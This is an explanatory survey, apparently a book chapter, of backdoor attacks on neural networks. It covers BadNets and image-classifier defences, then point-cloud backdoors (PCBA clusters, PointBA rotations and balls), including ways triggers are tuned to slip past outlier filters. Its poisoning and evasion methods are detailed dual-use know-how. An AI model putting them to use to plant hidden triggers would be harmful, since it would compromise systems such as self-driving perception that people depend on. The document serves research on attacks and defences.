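# Backdoor attacks beyond image classification: point clouds, visual object tracking and federated learning

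## What a backdoor is, and what changes with the input and the way of training

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally until an input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker wants. Tests on ordinary data do not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary data do not contain the trigger. Research on backdoors began in 2017 with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Researchers have since planted backdoors in models that process 3D point clouds (the unordered sets of points that a laser scanner produces), in trackers that follow one object through a video, and in models trained by federated learning, where many parties train a model together without pooling their data. The vocabulary and most of the early defences come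 from work on images.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe a user who cannot afford to train a network and outsources the job. The user chooses the architecture, supplies the training data and withholds a validation set. The user accepts the returned weights only if their accuracy on that set reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer therefore has to pass the accuracy check and still make the network fail whenever the trigger is present. The trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user chose the architecture, so one set of weights has to do both.

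To plant a backdoor in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies the label the attacker wanted. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. That corner is always dark in the originals, so no unaltered image could trigger the backdoor. They tested all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the images with the brightened pixel.

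They then used American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger and "speed limit" as the false label for stop signs. Depending on the sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With the yellow square, its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

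Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the patched image in a general form, which holds for every pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the original image, Δ is an image of the trigger with the same dimensions, and m is a mask with values between 0 and 1. The trigger replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. A BadNets sticker has m = 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A mask of 0.1 over the whole image would give a faint overlay, called a blended trigger.

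The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, M samples out of N. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, found that 1% and 5% are the usual choices. The smallest share in the BadNets digit experiments was 10%, but far smaller shares can work. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, altered 250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the network misclassified about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. The poisoning rate in this attack can be given as 0.5% of the data or as 5% of the target class, the class that the attacker wants as the wrong answer, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which figure each one uses.

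Two numbers measure a backdoor attack's success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean performance is how well the same model does on inputs without the trigger; for a classifier, this is its accuracy on those inputs. Neither number means much without the other. If the attacker's target were "speed limit", a network that gave that answer for every input would have an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be too low for anyone to use it. However, Abad and colleagues found that fewer than half of the defence papers reported clean accuracy.

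Gu and colleagues used a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned images have false labels. Anyone inspecting their data would see stop signs labelled as speed limits. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, but if a sticker appears only on real speed-limit signs, the network can learn the class from the signs and may not learn the sticker. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks that avoid this problem. One distorts images of the target class until they are hard to recognise, then adds the trigger, which becomes the easiest feature to learn. The other alters target-class images slightly, so that the network's internal representation of them is close to that of images with the trigger. Both attacks are limited to images of the target class, which caps the poisoning rate. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, altering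 every image of one class would poison 1% of the data.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is also an input altered to produce a wrong answer, but it fools a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker takes a trained network and computes a small change that pushes a particular image across a decision boundary. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a program, whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately. Planting one requires access during training, but afterwards the attacker needs only a trigger of their own design, such as a sticker, that works on any image. Universal adversarial perturbations also fool a model on many images with a single change, but Goldblum and colleagues judge them less effective than backdoor triggers.

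A large enough change to the input will confuse any model, backdoored or not, so some of an attack's apparent success may come from the disturbance rather than the poisoning. Testing a clean model on the same triggered inputs separates the two effects. Gu and colleagues did this in a version of the traffic-sign attack where any wrong class counted as success. The yellow square lowered the clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored model's from 86.4% to 1.3%. About eight points of the drop came from the square itself, and the rest came from the backdoor. This check matters more when the trigger is a rotation of a whole object or a patch in the middle of a video frame.

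### What the attacker can touch

In a poison-only attack, the attacker only alters training data. The victim chooses the settings and trains the model, and has no contact with the attacker. This can happen when companies scrape data from the web or buy it from crowdworkers. The attacker in BadNets had more access than this, but Goldblum and colleagues recount that a second group showed in the same year that relabelled images work without any access to the training, and that far fewer of them are needed. A poison-only attacker may still know a lot about the victim's model. Tran and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows its architecture and training algorithm. An attacker without this knowledge can train a surrogate model, design the trigger on it, and hope that the attack transfers to the victim's model.

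In a training-control attack, the setting of BadNets, the attacker trains the model and hands it over, and may change the learning rate, the loss function or even individual weights by hand. Victims can get such a model by outsourcing the training or by downloading it from a public repository. To test the second route, Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A network retrained from a clean American network scored 72.7% and 70.2%, which shows that part of the backdoor had survived retraining.

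The third kind of access occurs in federated learning, where each participant, or client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the result to a server. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a malicious client controls its data, its labels and the message it sends, but sees only a small part of the total data. Since nobody else looks at the client's data, the client does not need clean labels. The server cannot always inspect the message either, because some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' contributions.

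Success rates from these three positions are not directly comparable, because a 95% success rate is a weaker result for an attacker who wrote the loss function than for one who added a few files to a public data set.

### Point clouds, trackers and shared models

A point cloud is a list of coordinates with no natural order. Shuffle the list and the object is the same, so a network that reads it has to give the same output for every ordering. PointNet, which Charles Qi and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2017, achieves this in a simple way. It passes each point separately through one small network h, which turns the three coordinates into (typically) 1,024 features. For each feature it keeps only the largest value that any point reached, a step called max pooling, and a final network γ classifies the object from those maxima:

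f(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ( max over i of h(xᵢ) )

A maximum does not depend on the order of the points, and removing a point that holds no maximum would not change the output. The points that do hold one, which may be few, determine the class. A point added by an attacker can raise a feature but never lower one, and a handful of points in an unusual place may take over many of the maxima. The formula for the patched image does not carry over directly, because a point cloud has no grid of pixels to overwrite. The trigger has to be either a set of extra points, which a defender may try to catch by outlier removal (deleting points unusually far from their neighbours), or a movement of the existing points.

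A visual object tracker is given a box around an object in the first frame of a video and has to find that object in every later frame. It has no list of classes, so the object can be anything. The image crop that shows the tracker its object is called the template. For each new frame, the tracker cuts out a larger crop, the search region, around the place where it last found the object. A Siamese tracker passes both crops through the same network, slides the template's features across those of the search region, and places the new box where they match best. One-stream trackers, a later design, feed both crops together into a single Transformer, which compares them while extracting features.

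A visual object tracker doesn't predict classes, so a backdoor attack on it has no target class. An attacker may aim to put the box in the wrong place or to prevent a good match anywhere, and each aim needs its own definition of attack success rate. The trigger can go into the template, the search region or both. Unlike a classifier's errors, a tracker's errors also accumulate, because the position of each search region depends on the previous box. If the tracker loses its object for a few frames, it may search the wrong part of the picture from then on.

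Federated learning proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current shared model G(t) to a selection of clients. Client i trains it further on private data and arrives at a local model Lᵢ. The difference Lᵢ − G(t) is its update, and federated averaging is the rule by which the server combines the updates:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) · Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G(t))

The sum runs over the clients in the round, n is the total number of clients, and η is a learning rate that the server sets. If m clients take part and η = n/m, the new model is the average of their m local models. The rule gives every update the same weight and does not limit its size.

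Federated learning is a way of training, while point clouds and videos are kinds of input. A federated model may classify photographs, and its trigger can be a coloured patch, as in BadNets, but the attacker gains access to the model differently. Attacks on point clouds and videos need a new form of trigger, although they can still rely on poisoned files or a dishonest trainer, as attacks on image classifiers do.

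### Defences built for image classifiers

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned samples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network gives a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and that this difference should show in its activations, the outputs of its inner neurons. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample, and grouped them by label. For each label, they reduced the activations to ten dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups.

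The algorithm returns two groups even when there is no poison, so a further check is needed. The fastest check compares the sizes of the groups. Clean classes often split near the middle, at worst 70 to 30, while a digit class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable check retrains the network without the suspect group and tests how the new network classifies that group. With 10% poison in the MNIST digits, the clustering sorted 99.97% of samples correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. The method needs no trusted data, but the size check works only if the poison is a minority within its class.

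Spectral signatures, the defence that Tran and colleagues proposed, also works on the network's internal representation R(x) of each training image. For each class the defender subtracts the mean representation R̂, finds the direction v along which the remainder varies most, and scores every image by how far it lies along that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The defender then deletes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum of poisoned ones, and retrains. The idea is that a poisoned group far enough from the rest will create the direction of greatest variation. Tran and colleagues proved that this works when the squared distance between the two group means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share of the class. This is a distance of about 11σ at 5% poison and about 24σ at 1%. The condition is sufficient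 but not necessary, though it suggests that rarer poison has to be further from the clean images to be detected.

Clean-label attackers target this separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with a threshold that flags 135 images. For most pairs of classes the defence found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found about half, even though the experimenters had specified which class to search. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) argues more generally that such screening depends on the poison staying separable in a representation the network learned from the poisoned labels, and that an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind, can break that condition. Screening also requires having the training data in one place, and a federated server does not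 hold that data.

Trigger inversion starts from the finished model. In Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, the defender takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that would send images of all other classes there. In terms of the mask m and pattern Δ above, the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images, where ℓ is the classification error relative to the candidate class y and |m| is the size of the mask. A class with a backdoor has a shortcut leading to it, so its patch should come out unusually small. Wang and colleagues measure "unusually" by how far a patch size lies from the median, in units of the typical deviation, and flag a class above 2. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones below 2. There were false alarms too: in a face recogniser with 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 innocent classes along with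 the guilty one.

The defender needs the model, some clean labelled images, a list of classes to check, and a trigger that is small and fixed. The last requirement limits the method. Wang, Mei and colleagues observe in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that this kind of inversion misses triggers such as a change of image style, which have no fixed pattern of pixels to recover. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes Neural Cleanse as widely adopted, but rates blended triggers as substantially harder to detect than local patches.

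A defender can also test inputs as they arrive, without changing the model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with several clean ones and compares the model's predictions. A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 gets a different label nearly every time, but if the attacker's target class is 7, an 8 with the trigger is still classified as a 7 whatever image is laid over it. STRIP measures how much the predictions vary using entropy, which is high when they are uncertain and low when the model is sure of one class. It flags an input when the average entropy over the blended copies falls below a threshold, which the defender can set using only clean images. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on clean inputs, STRIP missed none of the triggered images in CIFAR-10 or a German traffic-sign set, and 1.85% of the MNIST digits with a small square as the trigger.

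STRIP needs only the model's outputs, but it relies on the trigger working on every input, even after that input is blended with others. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and mostly failed on two others. They conceded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered inputs.

The remaining option is to repair the model. Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons in the traffic-sign network that fired only when the sticker was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned this into a defence. It runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and deletes the least active first until clean accuracy drops by more than 4%. The ASR fell from 99% to 0% on a face recogniser and from 77% to 13% on a speech recogniser, but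 only from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the network to use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs, leaving no idle neurons to remove. To counter this, Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning, a little further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can miss a backdoor because clean images don't correct neurons that stay inactive on them. Pruning first and then fine-tuning handles both cases, and at best it reduced the ASR to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by 0.4%. The defender needs the model's weights and clean data. Wang and colleagues found that clean performance fell rapidly when they tried the combined method on their own traffic-sign model.

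None of these families has yet proved reliable, even on images. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 and ran 16 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. About 73% of the published defences relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10 for their evidence, and only 58% had been tested against an adaptive attacker. On the harder CIFAR-100, with 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures left an average ASR of nearly 80%. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors caught BadNets but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, only MetaSift, which screens data before training, removed the backdoors and kept the model usable. Against Narcissus on CIFAR-100, however, MetaSift cut clean accuracy to below 10%. Abad and colleagues ran every defence at its default settings, which they acknowledge probably understates how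 well several of them work. They did not test activation clustering, STRIP or fine-pruning, so the reliability of those three remains an open question.

Clean-label attacks remain a problem. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents one whose trigger is computed from a formula, without access to the victim's data. On CIFAR-10, a recent inversion method found no dominant target class, and a model detector returned a p-value of 0.99, which is no evidence of a backdoor. A fine-tuning defense given 5% of the clean data left clean accuracy at 94.54% and the ASR at 94.81%.

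## A cluster of extra points: the PCBA attack

A point cloud has no pixel grid, so an attacker cannot add a BadNets sticker or a faint overlay to it. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) instead used a small cluster of extra points close to the object as the trigger. Later papers call this attack PCBA, for point cloud backdoor attack. *Information Blackhole* (2026) lists inserted points and rotations of the object as the field's first two kinds of trigger.

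An attacker could also delete points or move them. Xiang and colleagues decided against both because the result depends on the points that are already there, so it differs from object to object, while a network learns a trigger best when it is the same every time. Added points can also come from a real thing. In their example a pedestrian carries a ball, the scanner records both, and a self-driving car takes the pedestrian for a car. An attacker who edits files could imitate the stray points that exhaust fumes cause. In symbols, the attack turns a cloud X into

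X ∪ V, with V = {u₁ + c, …, uₘ + c}

where c is the position of the cluster and the m vectors uᵢ give its shape. Xiang and colleagues optimise the two separately: the position so that the network learns the trigger, and the shape so that the trigger survives filtering.

### One donor among many

PCBA is a poison-only attack. In its threat model, a trainer collects labelled point clouds from the public, and one of the donors is malicious. This donor does not know which network the trainer will use and never sees the other donors' clean data, but has a small collection of similar clouds, enough to train a surrogate model.

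The attack has a source class and a target class, which in the street example are pedestrians and cars. The donor adds the cluster to a few pedestrians, labels them as cars and contributes them to the training data. This is a dirty-label attack because the labels are wrong. The trained network should classify pedestrians with the cluster as cars and everything else correctly.

### Finding the position on a surrogate

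The cluster's position has to be easy for the network to learn, but it also has to be near the object, because a classifier used on the road receives only the points inside a box around each object.

Xiang and colleagues reason that two networks trained on similar data will agree about what a typical chair or a typical toilet looks like, even if they draw the boundary between the two differently. If an extra point makes chairs look a little more like toilets to the surrogate, it will probably do so for the victim's network, and that network should then find the mislabelled chairs easier to learn. For the source-class objects in the attacker's collection, the search solves

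minimise over c: the average of d(c, X)

subject to: the average of p(t | X ∪ {c}) ≥ ε₀ + ε

d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of the object, p is the surrogate's probability for the target class t, and ε₀ is the average of that probability before the attacker adds anything. The search replaces the cluster with a single point and runs gradient descent on the average of λ · d(c, X) − log p(t | X ∪ {c}). While the constraint holds, the algorithm keeps multiplying λ by 1.5, which draws the point towards the object. When the constraint fails, it divides λ by 1.5, which gives the probability term more weight. After 3,000 steps from each of ten random starts, the attacker keeps the position closest to the object that met the constraint.

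The required gain ε is only 0.02, or two percentage points. Requiring a larger gain can force the point far away from the object, whereas on images a small change can push a whole group of pictures into another class. In a trial with chairs and toilets, the ASR generally rose as ε increased from 0.005 to 0.2, but even the smallest value gave 89%. The position seems to help the training slightly, while most of the effect seems to come from the mislabelled samples.

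To see what the search contributes, Xiang and colleagues ran 50 more chair-to-toilet attacks at random positions, scaled to the same average distance from the chairs. The best reached an ASR of 91.0%, compared with 94.0% for the optimised position, and some did badly. A random position can therefore work almost as well, but an attacker who cannot see the victim's network cannot tell whether the one they picked will. The experiment covered one class pair, and the search may matter more or less for others.

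### Matching the density of the cloud

Raw laser scans contain stray points, and outlier removal is a common way to clean them up. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, used it as a defence against adversarial examples. For each point xᵢ, the filter computes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

dᵢ = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

It then computes the mean d̄ and standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud, and keeps a point only if dᵢ is below d̄ + α · σ, where α sets how strict the filter is. Xiang and colleagues describe a two-sided version, with k = 2 and α = 1.1, which also deletes points whose neighbours are unusually close, so it can remove a cluster that is too loose or too tight.

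They solve this by giving the cluster the same density as the object. For each object, the attacker computes every point's average distance to its four nearest neighbours and takes the median. The attacker then tries a range of radii for the cluster and keeps the one that brings the cluster's neighbour distances closest to that median. Xiang and colleagues argue that a real ball wouldn't need this adjustment, because the scanner samples it at the same rate as the object beside it.

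The experiments compared four cluster shapes. The control is a regular grid of 32 points on a sphere with a fixed radius of 0.04 and no density matching. The three density-matched shapes are 32 random points on a sphere, 32 random points inside a ball, and random points on half a sphere, which imitates the side of a ball that faces a scanner. The random points fall differently in every cloud, as they would if a scanner recorded the same ball twice.

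### Results on ModelNet40 and KITTI

ModelNet40 is a benchmark of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, with 2,048 points each. Xiang and colleagues gave 1,000 objects to the attacker and 8,843 to the trainer, and kept 2,468 for testing. They also cut the labelled objects out of KITTI's laser scans of streets, sorted them into vehicles and humans, and reduced each to 256 points. They gave 200 of these objects to the attacker and 1,800 to the trainer, and kept 662 for testing.

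The experiments used nine class pairs. Seven came from ModelNet40, including chair to toilet and aeroplane to wardrobe, and two came from KITTI, human to vehicle and vehicle to human. Testing each pair with four shapes gave 36 attacks. The surrogate was always a PointNet. The victim was a PointNet, a PointNet++ (which applies the same idea to small neighbourhoods first) or a DGCNN (which links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph). The attacker added 15 poisoned objects to ModelNet40 (a poisoning rate of 0.17%) and 30 to KITTI (1.6%).

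The ASR was at least 87% for every attack on every network, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. In three of the ModelNet40 attacks, eight poisoned objects were enough for an ASR above 80%. The unmatched grid did about as well as the matched shapes, so the shape of the cluster hardly matters as long as nobody filters the input.

Max pooling helps to explain how 32 points can change the classification of an object with two thousand. Xiang and colleagues took one poisoned object from each of the 36 attacks and checked which points supplied the maxima in the victim's PointNet. In all 36 objects, these included points from the cluster.

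### When half the points disappear

The ModelNet40 classifiers use only 1,024 of the 2,048 points, picked at random, so each added point has about an even chance of being dropped. If the attacker adds five points, the chance of losing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The measured ASR for clusters of five was lower by about that much, but it still exceeded 80% in the three attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. With 32 points, the chance of losing them all is below one in a billion.

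Outlier removal raises the number of points the attacker needs. At k = 2 a point needs two close neighbours, so the filter will probably delete a cluster of fewer than three points. The chance that subsampling leaves none, one or two of the five is

0.5⁵ × (1 + 5 + 10) = 0.5

and the ASR did drop by about half. For a cluster of 15 points the same chance is only 0.4%. With 15 points or more, all three attacks stayed above 80% even with the filter on.

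### Outlier removal against PCBA

Neural Cleanse and similar methods search for image patches, so Xiang and colleagues judged them inapplicable and tested outlier removal instead. They filtered the test objects but not the training data. Defences built for point clouds came later, including *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) and *CloudFort* (2024). The table shows the ASR on PointNet, without and with the filter, for the unmatched grid and the random ball, one of the matched shapes.

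| Class pair | Unmatched grid, no filter | Unmatched grid, filter | Matched ball, no filter | Matched ball, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair to toilet | 94.0% | 49.0% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Vase to curtain | 93.0% | 9.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Laptop to chair | 95.0% | 51.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Night stand to table | 91.9% | 8.1% | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| Sofa to monitor | 95.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| Cone to lamp | 95.0% | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
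| Aeroplane to wardrobe | 94.0% | 63.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Human to vehicle (KITTI) | 96.4% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Vehicle to human (KITTI) | 89.1% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Across the three matched shapes, the lowest ASR with the filter on was 81% for PointNet and 80% for the other two networks. On ModelNet40 the unmatched grid often failed because the filter removed the whole cluster, but on KITTI the filter left the cluster almost intact. This may be because real scans are less even than sampled computer models, which widens the range of distances that the filter accepts.

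Later papers rate outlier removal more highly. Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, write that it easily removes PCBA's trigger. However, they tested it on the trigger from PointBA, another 2021 attack, which uses a ball of fixed size and position without density matching. Filtering the training data with k = 30 cut that ball's ASR on KITTI from 99.91% to 0.03%. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), a similar filter with the same k cut the ASR of a ball without density matching from 100% to 17.2%. Filtering only at test time is less effective. The ASR fell from 98.87% to 46.47% with k = 60 in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025), and to about 51% with k = 65 in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026).

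These results do not settle how a matched cluster would fare, but it may be vulnerable to a filter with a larger k. Xiang and colleagues matched the density over four neighbours and tested it with two. If k is larger than the number of points in the cluster, some of each cluster point's k nearest neighbours must lie across the gap, on the object. This raises the point's average distance to its neighbours, however well the spacing inside the cluster matches. Subsampling leaves about 16 of the 32 points, so k = 30 would already have this effect. Whether the filter would then delete the cluster depends on the width of the gap, which the placement search keeps small.

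### Compared with adversarial examples

An attacker might skip the poisoning and try an adversarial example instead. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018) reports a 100% success rate for scattered added points when the attacker knows the network. Xiang and colleagues tried the same approach without access to the victim's network. They added 32 points to each test object, optimised their positions until the surrogate predicted the target class, and passed the result to a victim trained on clean data. Success rates ranged from 0% to 45.5% across the nine class pairs and three networks. On PointNet++, the attack never succeeded for four of the nine pairs.

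Max pooling is the suspected cause, because two networks may take their maxima from very different points of the same cloud, even when they share an architecture and a training set. PCBA avoids the problem because the victim's network learns from the poisoned samples to respond to the cluster.

The backdoor attacker has altered the victim's training data and the adversarial attacker has not, so the gap in success measures how much that access helps. Adversarial methods have also improved, so the 2021 figures may overstate the backdoor's advantage today. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) had already raised success on unseen networks by up to 40%, although Xiang and colleagues put its success rate at under 65% even for an attacker who uses the victim's training set. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) continues this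 work by limiting the change to directions that different networks share.

### Aligned objects, a simulated ball and one source class

All the objects in ModelNet40 stand in a standard orientation, and Xiang and colleagues aligned the KITTI objects too. This matters because the trigger sits at a fixed coordinate, which is the same place on every chair only if all the chairs face the same way. In unaligned clouds, the ball would be in a different place relative to a pedestrian's body each time the pedestrian turned. Pedestrians turn much further than 10 degrees, but rotations smaller than that seem not to weaken a ball trigger. In the 2025 study *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, random rotations of up to 10 degrees during training left the ASR of PointBA's ball at about 99%.

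Xiang and colleagues inserted the points into finished clouds, including the street scans, rather than scanning a real ball. A real ball would hide part of the person behind it. The scanner would also record only the ball's near side, which the half-sphere imitates, but the half-sphere faces in a random direction instead of towards the scanner. In most of the KITTI attacks, the cluster has 32 points and the object 256. If the scanner samples both at the same rate, the ball needs about an eighth of the object's visible area. A pedestrian could carry such a ball, but it would be conspicuous on a car.

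The attacker's data also came from the same benchmark as the trainer's. An attacker who used a different scanner, or scanned objects in another city, would have a surrogate model less similar to the victim model, and the search for the cluster's position relies on that similarity.

Each attack covers a single source class, and the ASR counts only objects of that class. A cluster that makes the model classify chairs as toilets may not affect sofas, so an attacker who wanted to target both classes would probably have to poison samples from each. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* also uses one source class when it runs PCBA as a baseline. The restriction can help the attacker, because STRIP relies on the trigger working on every input.

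## Rotating and bending the shape: PointBA, IRBA and later triggers

PCBA puts something beside the object, but an attacker can also change the object itself. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents one trigger of each kind: a small ball and a slight rotation of the whole object. Both work on objects of any class, whereas PCBA needs a particular source class.

### One formula for two triggers

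Li and colleagues write both triggers as a single formula:

G(X) = (I − D) · X · A + D · B

X lists the n points of the cloud, one per row. A is a 3 × 3 matrix that moves every point by the same rule, B is a second list of n points, and I is the identity matrix. D is a diagonal matrix with a one where the point from B replaces the original and a zero where the original is kept and moved by A.

The formula rotates the whole object if D is all zeros and A is a rotation matrix. It replaces at most 5% of the points with a small object if A is the identity and D has ones for those points. Neither change alters the number of points in the cloud, whereas PCBA's cluster increases it.

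To keep the change small, Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on the total distance that the points move. For a rotation, this bound grows with the angle. Rotating by θ moves a point at distance d from the axis a straight-line distance of 2d · sin(θ/2), which is about 0.087 when θ is 5° and d is 1. If an object fits in a cube with sides of length 1 and turns about the cube's vertical centre line, no point is more than 0.71 from the axis, so a 5° rotation moves none by more than about 0.06.

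### Results with false labels

In the first version of the attack, the attacker alters 5% of the training data and gives the altered samples false labels. The victim then trains the network as usual. Li and colleagues tested the attack on ModelNet40, its ten-class subset ModelNet10, and ShapeNetPart, which has 16 categories. The ball had a radius of 0.05 and sat near a corner of the unit cube that holds each object. The rotation was 10 degrees about the vertical axis. Each cell of the table gives the ASR on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart, in that order. The last column is for a second version of the attack, which leaves the labels correct.

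| Network | Ball, false labels | Rotation, false labels | Ball, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.5 / 99.3 / 100% | 95.5 / 93.2 / 99.6% | 82.5 / 56.8 / 48.3% |
| PointNet++ | 97.5 / 98.6 / 99.1% | 95.2 / 94.7 / 94.5% | 53.8 / 66.0 / 48.6% |
| DGCNN | 100 / 100 / 99.5% | 94.8 / 97.5 / 99.9% | 46.8 / 50.9 / 66.6% |
| PointCNN | 97.8 / 97.0 / 97.5% | 95.8 / 93.1 / 100% | 63.4 / 61.2 / 51.4% |

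With false labels, the ASR averaged about 99% for the ball and about 96% for the rotation. Clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Li and colleagues report that a smaller rotation of about 5 degrees is enough for a high ASR, and that larger angles add little (93.6% at 20 degrees, 93.2% at 40). But the ASR was only 27.9% at the smallest angle they tried.

Li and colleagues got the idea from earlier adversarial attacks, which had shown that rotation alone can make a network without a backdoor misclassify its input. This effect probably explains little of the ASR here, because a clean network's errors would tend to spread over many classes, and the ASR counts only predictions of the attacker's target class.

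### Making the shape hard to learn from

In the clean-label version, the attacker alters only samples of the target class, which is tables on ModelNet10. Adding the ball alone gave an ASR of only 23.8% with PointNet++, because the network can rely on the table's shape instead.

Li and colleagues therefore rotate each poisoned table by up to 25 degrees before they add the ball. Using a network already trained on clean data, they search for the rotation that puts the table's features as far as possible from those of the other tables. This makes the shape a poor guide to the class, so the network relies on the ball instead. At test time the attacker adds the ball without rotating the shape. One of the clean-label attacks on images uses the same idea.

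The optimised rotation raised the ASR to 53.8%. A random rotation alone raised it to 40.2%, so more than half of the gain does not depend on the search or the clean network. On ShapeNetPart, the random rotation accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

The ASR also varies a lot with the target class. Li and colleagues poisoned half of the target class each time, which yields few samples when the class is small. The ASR was 64.5% for chairs, which make up 22.2% of ModelNet10, and 23.1% for bathtubs, which make up 2.7%. Poisoned samples prepared with PointNet++ also work on other networks to some extent, with an ASR of 68.1% on PointNet but only 38.3% on DGCNN.

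### Why rotation augmentation removes a rotation trigger

Many trainers rotate each object by a random angle during training so that the network can handle objects facing different ways. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* tested how this affects a 10-degree rotation trigger. The ASR was 97.5% with random angles between 0 and 10 degrees, 11.7% with angles up to 20 degrees, and 3.4% with angles up to a full turn.

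The explanation given there is that augmentation produces clean samples with the same rotation as the poisoned ones, and the numbers fit this well. Augmentation also rotates the poisoned samples by a random angle. In the first case, clean objects end up between 0 and 10 degrees and poisoned ones between 10 and 20, so the two groups stay separate. In the second case, clean objects cover the range from 0 to 20 degrees, so an object at exactly 10 degrees is in the middle of that range, where correctly labelled objects far outnumber poisoned ones.

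Li and colleagues had themselves noticed that augmentation stopped their rotation trigger, but only if it turned the objects about the same axis as the trigger did. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* reports that random turns of at most 10 degrees about the vertical axis cut the ASR from 96.68% to 7.66%. This seems to conflict with the 97.5% above, unless the angles went in both directions, which would make the clean and poisoned ranges overlap.

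Outlier removal has almost no effect on a rotation, which preserves every distance between points, but it does affect the ball. Li and colleagues found that attack success dropped by only about eight percentage points even when the filter compared each point with its 20 nearest neighbours, whereas later studies with 30 or more neighbours found much larger drops. The size of the ball may also explain some of this difference. Li and colleagues allowed it up to 5% of the points, about 51 out of 1,024, while the IRBA experiments gave it 1%, about ten points, which is far fewer than the 30 neighbours in their filter.

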